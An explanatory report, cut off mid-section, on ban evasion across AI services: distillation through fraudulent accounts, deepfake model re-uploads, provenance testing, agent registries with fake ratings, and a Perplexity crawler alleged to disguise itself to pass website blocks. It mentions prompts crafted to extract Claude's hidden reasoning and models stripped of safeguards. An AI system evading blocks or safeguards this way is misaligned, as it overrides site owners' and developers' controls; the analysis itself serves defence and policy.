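None of this excuses fake identities or stolen cards. A lab can be wrong to open thousands of fraudulent accounts even if training on another model's answers is normal, and an AI company can screen for those accounts without first deciding whether such training is acceptable.

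### Detection, shared evidence and less useful answers

Anthropic says it has built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordination across many accounts. It has not published their precision or recall. Such a classifier has to be very accurate, because distillers are presumably a tiny share of customers, just as ban evaders are a tiny share of Wikipedia editors.

Companies can also share information about banned customers. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities, and Team Cymru has given AI companies the addresses of the relays it found. An operator banned by one company will often still be a customer of another, so a shared record could expose a new account before the operator has used it much. But the addresses go out of date, and an innocent customer may now be renting a server that hosted a relay last month. A mistaken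 entry could also lock a customer out of several companies' services at once.

Competition law is another obstacle, since regulators may object if rivals exchange information about customers and then all refuse to serve the same ones. According to RANE (2026), Anthropic asked Congress in its June letter to clarify the antitrust rules so that labs can share information about distillation. In an April memo, the White House had already promised to alert companies to foreign campaigns and let them coordinate their defences, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

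A different approach is to make the answers less useful for training. Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, and Anthropic has introduced measures to stop them from collecting these traces. The measures apply to every customer, so a distiller can't avoid them by changing accounts. But labs have responded with prompts meant to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning, and the measures may also deprive honest customers of explanations they would have liked to read.

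### Identity checks

Anthropic now asks some users to prove who they are. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images.

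The notice doesn't mention customers who use Claude only through the API, and it directs people who want to appeal a ban to the claude.ai website. It is therefore unclear whether the checks cover API-only accounts, which can send thousands of requests an hour. Anthropic has separately tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploit most often.

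OpenAI introduced organisation verification for API customers in April 2025. To use its most advanced models, an organisation must have someone submit a government ID. Under the launch terms, one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

That limit works like a weak version of Friedman and Resnick's once-only identifier. One person could verify four organisations in nine months, so assembling a network of 20,000 verified organisations in that time would take at least 5,000 people's documents. If OpenAI also refused documents it had seen on a banned account, a banned operator would need another person's documents for each return.

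People can still lend or sell their identities. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes brokers who create fake credentials and a trade that may exploit people who supply biometric data. Stricter checks raise the price of an account but also increase demand for other people's faces and passports.

To stop churn, a company also has to compare each new applicant with the people it has banned. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its safety and legal obligations. It doesn't say whether that includes checking a new user's face or passport against those of banned users.

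### Objections to identity checks

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and some would say less if the company also had their passport. Anthropic says it doesn't copy ID images to its own systems, train models on them or share them for marketing. But it would hand over identity data in response to a valid legal demand. Personhood credentials would reveal less, but wouldn't be enough for a company that must exclude customers from particular countries.

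Any store of identity documents may also leak. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at an outside customer-service company might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. Having a specialist such as Persona hold the documents keeps them off the AI company's systems, but puts documents from many companies' customers in one place. The operators whom the checks are meant to stop could use leaked documents to open new accounts.

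The identity checks will exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic accepts only physical documents, which rules out anyone who has just a digital ID or no official ID. It allows several attempts and a manual review when verification fails, and banned users can appeal.

Many of the people whom regional bans exclude are doing ordinary work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Those researchers may have used relays only because they had no permitted way to buy access.

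### Reserving the strongest capabilities

A company can let almost anyone use its ordinary models and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for customers it has vetted. This is a newcomer penalty, but it leaves most of the service open to new customers. A banned operator who returns under a new name regains access only to the ordinary models, which limits what they gain by changing names.

Anthropic's biology cases partly support this. A researcher working on bird flu used Claude from an unsupported region over several weeks, but safeguards on the stronger models shifted the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models available. Anthropic judged that these models gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

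Classifiers alone were less effective where the same research could lead to a medicine or a poison. In two cases involving venoms and toxins, they allowed most of the work, as Anthropic had designed them to. A classifier can detect that a question concerns a toxin, but it can't reliably determine how someone intends to use the answer. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users, with information about the customer's institution and enough stored data to detect misuse.

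The company also says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. That fits the theory, although distillers may have preferred models that were easier to access.

Vetting gives thieves more reason to steal a trusted customer's key, and a trusted institution may employ someone who shouldn't have access. Vetting also favours scientists at well-known universities over those at small companies or in poorer countries, who may have equally good reasons to ask. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers could earn trust by accepting worse treatment at first, but good behaviour on an ordinary account may never be enough to show that someone is a biologist.

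### Rules for cloud providers

Most of these checks are voluntary. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and require their foreign resellers to do the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained certain powerful AI models. The identity requirement came from a 2021 presidential order, and the reporting requirement from a 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not seem to have issued a final rule.

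The proposal would have applied to companies that rent out computing power on which customers run their own software. It probably would not have covered a company that only sells answers from its own model. Relays use Claude through cloud platforms as well as through Anthropic's own service, and the proposal might have covered some accounts on those platforms. Even then, the provider would have learned who owned the relay's account but not who was sending requests through it.

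Export controls have a similar gap. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export-control official, told Fortune (2026) in June. He pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then in committee that would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that the US government can already pursue the resellers.

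A company that can't reliably tell its customers apart may have to treat them all alike. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence in China and elsewhere could use them. Reuters reports that Anthropic then disabled both models worldwide.

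## AI model weights uploaded again after removal

An AI company that runs its models on its own servers can cut off a banned customer. Other developers publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file can copy, alter and run it on their own computers. Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image generators, are released this way.

People usually get these files from a model hub, a website where anyone can upload and download models. The dominant hub, Hugging Face, held over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Many are fine-tuned variants, which are existing models that somebody trained further on a small set of examples.

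A popular method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a small add-on file. If one layer of a model is a table *W* of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, the add-on supplies a table *B* of 4,000 by 16 and a table *A* of 16 by 4,000, and the model uses *W* + *BA*. The add-on needs 128,000 new numbers for that layer instead of 16 million. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that an add-on depicting a particular person needs as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes of training on a consumer computer.

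A banned person has to come back to cause more trouble, but anyone with a downloaded copy of a removed model, not only its original uploader, can upload it again under another name. Even if no copies remain, someone can train a replacement.

### From Civitai to Hugging Face

The best counts are of add-on models that depict real people. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a hub for image generators, for models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 downloads each. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer look at 2,083 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

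For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and relied on names, tags and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy" and only 77 models "nude". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such labels off. At the time, it allowed the models themselves as long as the sample images on their pages were decent.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. Civitai gave uploaders short notice, and users organised on Discord to save the models.

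Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that copies of many of them were on Hugging Face. The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", which hid their purpose from both Hugging Face and people looking for them, so the archivists built a separate website where users could enter a model's old name, address or hash (a short code computed from the file) to get a link to the copy.

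The journalist found the copies through the same website. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025) had collected data on Civitai's models and gave the journalist a list of the deleted ones, with their hashes. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so roughly a tenth had turned up on Hugging Face within two months. The search could find only copies the archivists had indexed, so the true share may be higher.

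Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media, which found no explicit ban on models of real people in the company's policy. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a Hugging Face rule against content published without the consent of the people represented, which would seem to cover such models. Either Hugging Face had changed the wording, or 404 Media and the researchers read it differently.

The following week, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that just a few users had uploaded much of the material. Many of the add-ons had file names indicating that they were for pornographic image generators, which clearly broke Hugging Face's rule against sexual content made without consent. After Transformer sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face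 hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many similar tools on the site. Most of the earlier uploaders still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their files were gone.

These uploaders could keep their own names and had to rename only the models. The break-even rule also fits them poorly, because a new upload is free and few of them can have uploaded for the money. Tips on Civitai for all 34,439 models came to about $1,500, or four cents per model.

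### Matching a copy to the original

The simplest way to recognise a returning file is by its hash. SHA-256, the method Civitai uses, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Identical files always produce the same code, and different files practically never do. A hub can compute the code for each upload and compare it with the codes of removed models, without running the model or knowing what it depicts. The codes for 50,000 models would take up less than two megabytes.

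Hash matching fails after any change to the file. Editing one character of the description stored inside it produces an entirely different hash, even though the model works exactly as before. The archivists had a reason to leave the files unchanged, since their index used the hashes to identify files for users. Hugging Face could therefore probably have blocked most of the copies 404 Media found by checking uploads against Wagner and Cetinic's list. An uploader who cared more about evading the hub's checks than about preserving an archive would be harder to catch this way.

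A fingerprint is a compact description of a model that should stay nearly the same when the model changes slightly. One approach is to compare the weights. Suppose four of the numbers that a removed add-on contributes to a model are 0.20, −0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, and the matching numbers from a new upload are 0.21, −0.48, 0.09 and 0.41. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.999. The comparison should use the product *BA* rather than the separate tables *B* and *A*, because different pairs of tables can have the same product, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both make 12.

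Other fingerprints compare models' outputs, or the activity inside the models while generating them. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* and consider it immature. Other researchers have shown that some early methods for generative models are unreliable and easy to defeat, and nobody knows how well the newer ones withstand deliberate alteration.

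No fingerprint of the removed file would reliably catch a replacement trained from scratch on new photographs, because the new model would depict the same person without being a copy.

### Testing where a model came from

Sometimes a screener can't inspect the weights because the suspected copy runs behind someone else's website. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a way to test whether a suspect model derives from a given parent using only queries. The test relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to keep answering much as their parents do.

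1. The tester writes many short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
2. The suspect, the parent and several unrelated "control" models all receive the same prompts, and the tester records the first token that each produces.
3. The tester calculates how often the suspect agrees with the parent and how often it agrees with each control.
4. For each control, a z-test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, gives a p-value. This is the chance of seeing so large a gap if the suspect were really no closer to the parent than to that control.
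5. The tester concludes that the suspect derives from the parent only if the gap is significant for every control. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.5% and the largest no more than 5%, with the limits for the others in between. This correction, called Holm–Bonferroni, keeps the overall risk of a false alarm from chance at 5%.

Suppose the suspect's output matches the parent's on 40% of prompts, the closest control's on 37%, and the other controls' far less often. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value for the closest control is about 8%, so the test doesn't classify the suspect as a derivative. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value falls to 0.8% and the suspect is classified as a derivative.

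Using more prompts therefore catches more derived models, but it also picks up weak similarities between models that only had similar training. Nikolić and colleagues checked whether the test could find each model's parent among all the candidates, using more than 600 language models from Hugging Face.

| Prompts | Models of 1–4 billion parameters: precision | Recall | Models under 1 billion: precision | Recall |
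|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. If the tester already suspected a particular parent, precision was close to 100%.

The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. A medical model's answers will match another medical model's more often than a general model's, whether or not the two medical models are related. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the test, and note that deliberate changes to a model's answers could hide its origin.

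A hub that has removed a variant of Stable Diffusion or Llama needs to know whether a new upload derives from that variant. Showing that it derives from the original model is little evidence of this, because thousands of innocent variants may derive from the same permitted model. Testing for descent from the removed variant would require other variants of the same model as controls, and Nikolić and colleagues used only original models.

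The same difficulty arises with models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, with a title that advertised it for cyberattacks. Another version with its safeguards removed, from the same uploader, stayed up under a title that didn't mention attacks. A provenance test would link both versions to GLM-5.3, which Hugging Face already knew. It had to decide whether an unrestricted model is acceptable if its uploader doesn't say what it is for. Stokel-Walker notes that this has become more of an issue since Nvidia bought Hugging Face.

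### Checking a complaint without making the image

Suppose a woman finds a model with her name on it and tells the hub that it produces nude images of her. If the hub does the obvious check, running the model and comparing the results with her photograph, it could create new intimate images of her, which is the harm she is complaining about. Asking the model for an ordinary portrait would reduce the risk but not remove it. Hawkins and colleagues quote one uploader who warned that a model tended to produce explicit images because of its training images.

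Mai and colleagues treat detecting re-uploaded models as an unsolved problem. Social media companies find copies of abusive images with perceptual hashes, which give similar codes to pictures that look alike, but no equivalent exists for models that produce such images.

Some methods examine an add-on without generating anything. One feeds random noise through a model with the add-on attached and classifies the resulting internal activity. Researchers have used it to detect add-ons specialised for child sexual abuse material. This method identifies a category of content but not a person. In other work, researchers have partly reconstructed the faces used in training from an add-on's weights alone, so a hub might one day compare a complainant's photograph with the weights. No one has yet shown that this is accurate enough for moderation.

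The hub must also decide what the model is for. Someone can make nude images of a woman by combining an add-on that reproduces her face with a separate pornographic generator, but neither file can do this alone. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 criminalises image generators made for this kind of abuse, so the offence depends on the maker's intention. A file called "Test model" offers little evidence of that intention. Civitai's ban on all models of real people is easier to apply because the purpose doesn't matter, but it also removes models that people use for satire.

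American federal law requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request and to look for identical copies. It is unclear whether a model could count as an image. Official guidance in both countries treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, but weights don't usually store pictures in that way. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers tested 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in a model's training data and recovered only 109 near copies. Add-ons trained on 20 pictures may well retain more, but they have been studied much less.

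### Taking over an abandoned publisher name

A hub's users also face the reverse problem, in which a bad model appears under a trusted name. Software usually fetches a model by its publisher's name and the model's title. If the publisher deletes its account and the hub releases the name, an outsider can register it and upload a different model under the old title, which other people's programs may then download. The outsider gets the abandoned name for free, whereas people who buy reputable journals pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for that kind of trust.

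In a 2025 report, the security company Palo Alto Networks used the term "model namespace reuse" for an outsider registering the name of a publisher whose account has disappeared. This can also affect models that a publisher has transferred to a new owner. The hub redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users don't have to update their software, but the redirect stops working if the old publisher's account disappears and an outsider registers the name. The company's researchers took over such names and got their own code to run on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, whose catalogues still listed the models. In response, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking customers from deploying them.

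Users can protect themselves by telling their software to fetch one exact version, which the hub identifies by a hash. An outsider who takes over a deleted name can't produce a different file with the same hash. Any change to a file changes its hash, which makes hashes reliable here but easy to evade when a hub is looking for altered copies. A hub could also close the gap by never making a deleted name available again.

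The type of file partly determines what the outsider can do with the name. Some formats, such as SafeTensors, hold only numbers, while others can carry code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a scanner that loads each model in isolation and monitors what it does to the computer. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in about six weeks. The scanner that Hugging Face uses, which checks the file for suspicious functions, detected 56% of those 41. One model that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine had been up for three days and had 108 downloads.

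Only about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models was malicious, and even a 0.1% false positive rate would have meant 105 false alarms. Ali and Case's scanner had no false positives on a separate test set. It took a median of 12 seconds per model, so one machine could check all 105,000 in about two weeks. Uploading a model under a new name doesn't defeat this screening, because the scanner tests how each file behaves. It can't detect a model whose harm lies in the pictures or text it produces.

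### Hosts, payment and search

A hub can't recall copies of model weights that people have already downloaded. It can still make a model harder to find and use, and banning a few prolific uploaders might help. One user uploaded 975 of the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, while half of the uploaders contributed only one each.

A hub has much more control when it runs the model itself. Hugging Face hosts free demos, called Spaces, that visitors can use in their browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that returned only an error message, and logged visitors' requests. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in a photograph. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people. Most of those targeted would never have an add-on made to depict them, so removing every such add-on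 would not help them. A general image editor needs only a photograph, and seven of the nine leading editing models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tried removed a woman's clothing when asked.

But here the request and the result both pass through the hub's computers, where it could block them. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces and found that 3% checked their output and none checked the request. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote in a letter that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but said that filtering the whole platform was not technically possible (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). That may be true of 1.5 million demos running all sorts of programs, but it is less convincing for the popular image editors, because a ready-made checker for explicit images exists. An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems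 designed to make such images and those without reasonable safeguards against them.

Pressure from payment companies has so far achieved more than complaints about individual models. It helped persuade Civitai to remove at least 50,000 models, while Hugging Face took down some files in response to Transformer's lists of links. Civitai had revenue to lose, unlike the archivists who moved the models. Payment companies are poor judges of what people should be allowed to publish, and they answer to no court when they threaten to withdraw service. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin.

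Websites that publish the finished images also depend on other companies. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study of 38 sites devoted to sexual deepfakes. Cloudflare appeared most often as a host, Google as a supplier of security certificates and adverts, and Proton as an email provider. Those companies could refuse to serve the sites, but some sites would find replacements, and people could still make images at home.

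Disrupting search may be the easiest way to limit access to re-uploaded models. The archivists gave their copies meaningless names to avoid Hugging Face's moderators, so users depended on one outside index to find them. If the index's host closed it or search engines stopped listing it, the files would still be on the hub but hardly anybody could find them. Before that happened, moderators could use the index to locate the copies, as 404 Media did, and remove them. Hugging Face could also use its own search this way. When Bouchaud and Semenzin searched it for demos tagged as unsafe for work, it returned tools for undressing people. The archivists could put a new index on another domain for a couple of dollars, but they would have to tell their users where it was, and moderators could read the same announcement.

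## AI agents relaunched under fresh identities

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it plan a task, use tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and choose its next step from the results. People now send agents to read websites, buy services and hire other agents. Before a website or marketplace can ban a bad agent, it has to decide what the ban applies to.

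### Four things a ban could apply to

A person who opens many accounts is still one person, but an operator can copy an agent in seconds. A service could apply a ban to the agent's model, the running copy, the key that signs its messages, or its principal (the person or organisation accountable for what it does).

Chan, Wei and colleagues call a running copy of an AI agent an "agent instance" (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025). Each instance has its own user, memory, tools and history, much as a computer can run several copies of one program with different documents open. A private key is a long secret number that produces digital signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

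| Ban applies to | Who else it affects | How the operator returns |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Everyone else whose agent runs on it | Switches to another model |
| Running copy | Nobody | Starts a new copy with the same instructions and memory |
| Key | Any other agent that shares it | Generates a new key for free |
| Principal | All of the principal's other agents | Finds another person or company to act as principal |

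Banning the model affects far too many people, and the operator can replace a banned copy or key with almost no effort or expense. Only banning the principal forces the operator to replace something scarce.

An agent can also keep the same key while the model behind it changes. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an operator could register an agent, earn it a good reputation and then secretly swap its model for a malicious one. The agent's record would then describe the old model.

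### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Each agent gets a number, and other parties can post ratings linked to that number. Anyone can register an agent without saying who they are. The owner can also sell the number, and the ratings go with it, so someone can buy a good record, as they can by buying an established journal.

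For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
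| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Going by the second row, only about 12,000 of the agents, or 7%, had a valid description file that named a service. On Ethereum, more than half had no link to a file. Some owners had reserved a number for later, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot, for example, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 agents to other addresses. An idle registration is therefore poor evidence of planned abuse, but it gives an operator a spare identity to switch to after a ban.

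The registry's only safeguard against fake ratings is that an agent's owner and authorised operators cannot rate it. An owner can get around this by opening another account. The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating and, on request, calculates a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, one more rating of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm* moves the average to any target *τ*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

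Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would slow this down, but it would still be cheap. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *τ* would take *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with five ratings averaging 80 would need five more to reach 90, which would cost a total of 1.4 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one, so the costs in the table are also the median costs of faking a score of 90.

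The market is small too. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments, which is 259 times the cost of one rating there. Payments received are only a rough guide to what a fraudster could gain, but the difference is large enough to make faking ratings worthwhile.

Cheap ratings undermine any newcomer penalty that ends once an agent has built a record. On Base, 100 perfect ratings cost about 27 cents, so an operator who returns under a new number can buy what looks like a long record on the first day.

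### Tracing reviewers through their money

A new blockchain account can't post a rating until somebody sends it currency to pay the transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for reviewers who might be working together.

1. For each reviewer's account, they found the first account that had sent it money.
2. They then looked for that account's own first funder, and so on back to the start of the chain.
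3. They grouped reviewers whose chains led to the same starting account, including reviewers on different blockchains.
4. They left out funders that were programs rather than ordinary accounts, because many unrelated people may use the same program.

A shared funder is a persistent trait, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers have the same owner. Many people fund their first account from the same cryptocurrency exchange, for instance, and the method could group them if the exchange pays out from an ordinary account. The reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion of common ownership, at least for the largest groups. Accounts in those groups rated long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers posted all 29,444 ratings.

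Few reviewers seem to have been customers. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually accept.

When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had none left. Among agents that kept some ratings, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, which suggests that the coordinated reviewers had been inflating scores there. The median rose by nine points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed on Base. Some of the coordinated reviewers may have been automated scoring services rather than accounts hired to praise agents.

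The study counts coordinated reviewers, so it is mainly evidence of Sybil attacks. It does not show how many operators dropped one agent and registered another.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, capping the combined influence of accounts that share a funder, and requiring proof of payment with each rating. The cap would work until operators began funding their accounts from separate sources. An operator who owns both the agent and the reviewer can get around the proof-of-payment requirement by paying themselves, losing only the fee.

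The technology may still change a good deal. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had been finalized.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Honest ratings would not solve the whole problem, because an agent's operator can build a good reputation in order to exploit it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice using two measures that run from 0 to 1. The reputation level *F* measures how good an agent's ratings are, and the maturity *M* measures how much evidence supports them. An agent with perfect scores from three customers has a high *F* and a low *M*.

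*F* and *M* together determine demand, *v*(*F*, *M*), which is the value of the business customers entrust to the agent each period. In the paper's numerical examples, *v* is the square root of *F* × *M*, so an agent needs both good ratings and a long record to attract much business.

In each period the operator can stay honest or cash in. If it stays honest, it earns a share *f* of the business as a fee and keeps its reputation. If it cashes in, it keeps a larger share *θ* of the customers' money, but pays a reset cost *k* and starts again with little reputation. The reset cost includes the price of a new identity and the effort of winning customers back.

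The operator also values later income less than current income. If *β* is 0.9, a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar in every period from now on is worth 1/(1 − *β*), or $10.

The full model has to be solved by computer, but it becomes simple if reputations change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed. Suppose a new identity attracts business of *v*₀ and the operator runs it honestly after the reset. Cashing in then pays when

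*θv* − *k* + *βfv*₀/(1 − *β*) > *fv*/(1 − *β*).

Demand *v* appears on both sides. A better reputation encourages honesty by raising the future fees an operator would lose by cheating, but it also encourages theft by raising the amount of customers' money the operator could take. Temptation grows with reputation if *θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*), that is, if the share an operator can steal once exceeds the value of all future fees on the same business. In Friedman and Resnick's model, by contrast, the gain from cheating is the same for everyone.

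### A worked case

Under the paper's baseline values, an agent earns a 6% fee, while a cheat can keep 70%. If the best possible agent handles $10,000 of business per period, the reset cost is $500 and a new identity attracts $100 of business. With *β* at 0.9, future fees are worth ten times 6%, or 60% of one period's business. This is less than the 70% from cheating, so the temptation to cheat grows with reputation.

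An agent with $5,000 of business earns $300 a period, which makes staying honest worth $3,000. Cashing in brings $3,500, minus the $500 reset cost, plus $54 in small fees the new identity will earn. The total is $3,054, so the operator gains slightly by cheating. Cashing in is more profitable than staying honest for the operator of any agent with more than about $4,460 of business.

A deposit can change this. Suppose the marketplace requires each agent to deposit 10% of the business it handles and keeps the deposit if the agent cheats. While the money is locked up, the operator loses the income it could have earned elsewhere, which is 3% of the deposit per period.

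| Business per period | Honest, no deposit | Cashing in, no deposit | Honest, 10% deposit | Cashing in, 10% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,200 | $954 | $1,140 | $751 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,054 | $2,850 | $2,551 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 | $5,700 | $5,551 |

With a deposit of about 8%, operators would earn just enough more by being honest at every level. Unlike a flat entry fee, the deposit grows with the agent's business, so a small newcomer doesn't have to find a large sum. It also works without anyone knowing who the operator is.

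Honest operators bear the cost of the deposit. At $10,000 of business, the 10% deposit ties up $1,000 and costs the operator $30 per period, or 5% of the fee income. Gatta and colleagues also show that a larger deposit makes extra business less profitable, so an honest operator puts less effort into quality. They warn that a deposit could encourage fraud if locking up the money cost more than the fees brought in.

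The result depends heavily on the reset cost. If starting again were free, cashing in would be profitable at every level of reputation, and the 10% deposit would no longer prevent it. Registering on ERC-8004 costs very little, so an agent there has a substantial reset cost only if customers are slow to trust newcomers, and fake ratings help newcomers gain that trust sooner.

Operators are also less likely to cheat when they value future income more. If a dollar in the next period were worth 95 cents to them instead of 90, future fees would be worth 120% of one period's business, and no operator in the example would cheat, even without a deposit. An operator who expects a ban soon anyway has little reason to value future fees so highly.

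These values are illustrative and were not measured in a real market. The model also assumes that misconduct always has consequences. In practice, somebody has to decide whether an agent cheated or merely did poor work, and a wrong decision would cost an honest operator its deposit.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

On most of the web, an agent's identity is much weaker than a registered number. It is a line of text, called a user agent, that the software sends to a website to name the program. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular programs to stay away, or it can block them. But the software's operator writes the user agent and can change it freely.

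In August 2025, Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared programs to read websites that had blocked it. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe complaints from Cloudflare customers who had blocked Perplexity's two declared programs but found that Perplexity could still read their pages.

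Cloudflare's staff bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, told all automated visitors to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave detailed answers about their contents. According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked the declared crawler, a second visitor arrived, presenting itself as Chrome on a Mac. It used IP addresses that were not on Perplexity's published list and switched between networks.

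Cloudflare estimated that the undeclared visitor made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared program. It said it had recognised the visitor through machine learning and network signals, which stay the same when the user agent changes. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT stopped at the block and no second visitor followed.

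Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) responds that the company's software fetches a page only when a user asks a question that needs it, and does not store the page or train on it. On this view, blocking the software blocks a person who has chosen to read the web through an assistant. Perplexity also disputed the numbers. It said that Cloudflare had mistaken the traffic of Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, for Perplexity's, and that Perplexity used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

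If that figure is right, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of the traffic that Cloudflare attributed to it. Outsiders can't settle this, and both companies have an interest in the answer, Cloudflare because it sells protection against bots. But the mistake Perplexity alleges would not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on the test sites. Some of its 45,000 requests through Browserbase might have reached those pages, but Perplexity would then still have used software that did not carry its name to reach pages whose owners had blocked it.

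The argument about users is stronger. A person may reasonably want an assistant to read a public page for them, and a block aimed at mass copying may also stop that. But this argument doesn't justify hiding who is making the request. A site owner who can see that a request comes from Perplexity on a user's behalf can decide whether to allow it.

### Signed requests

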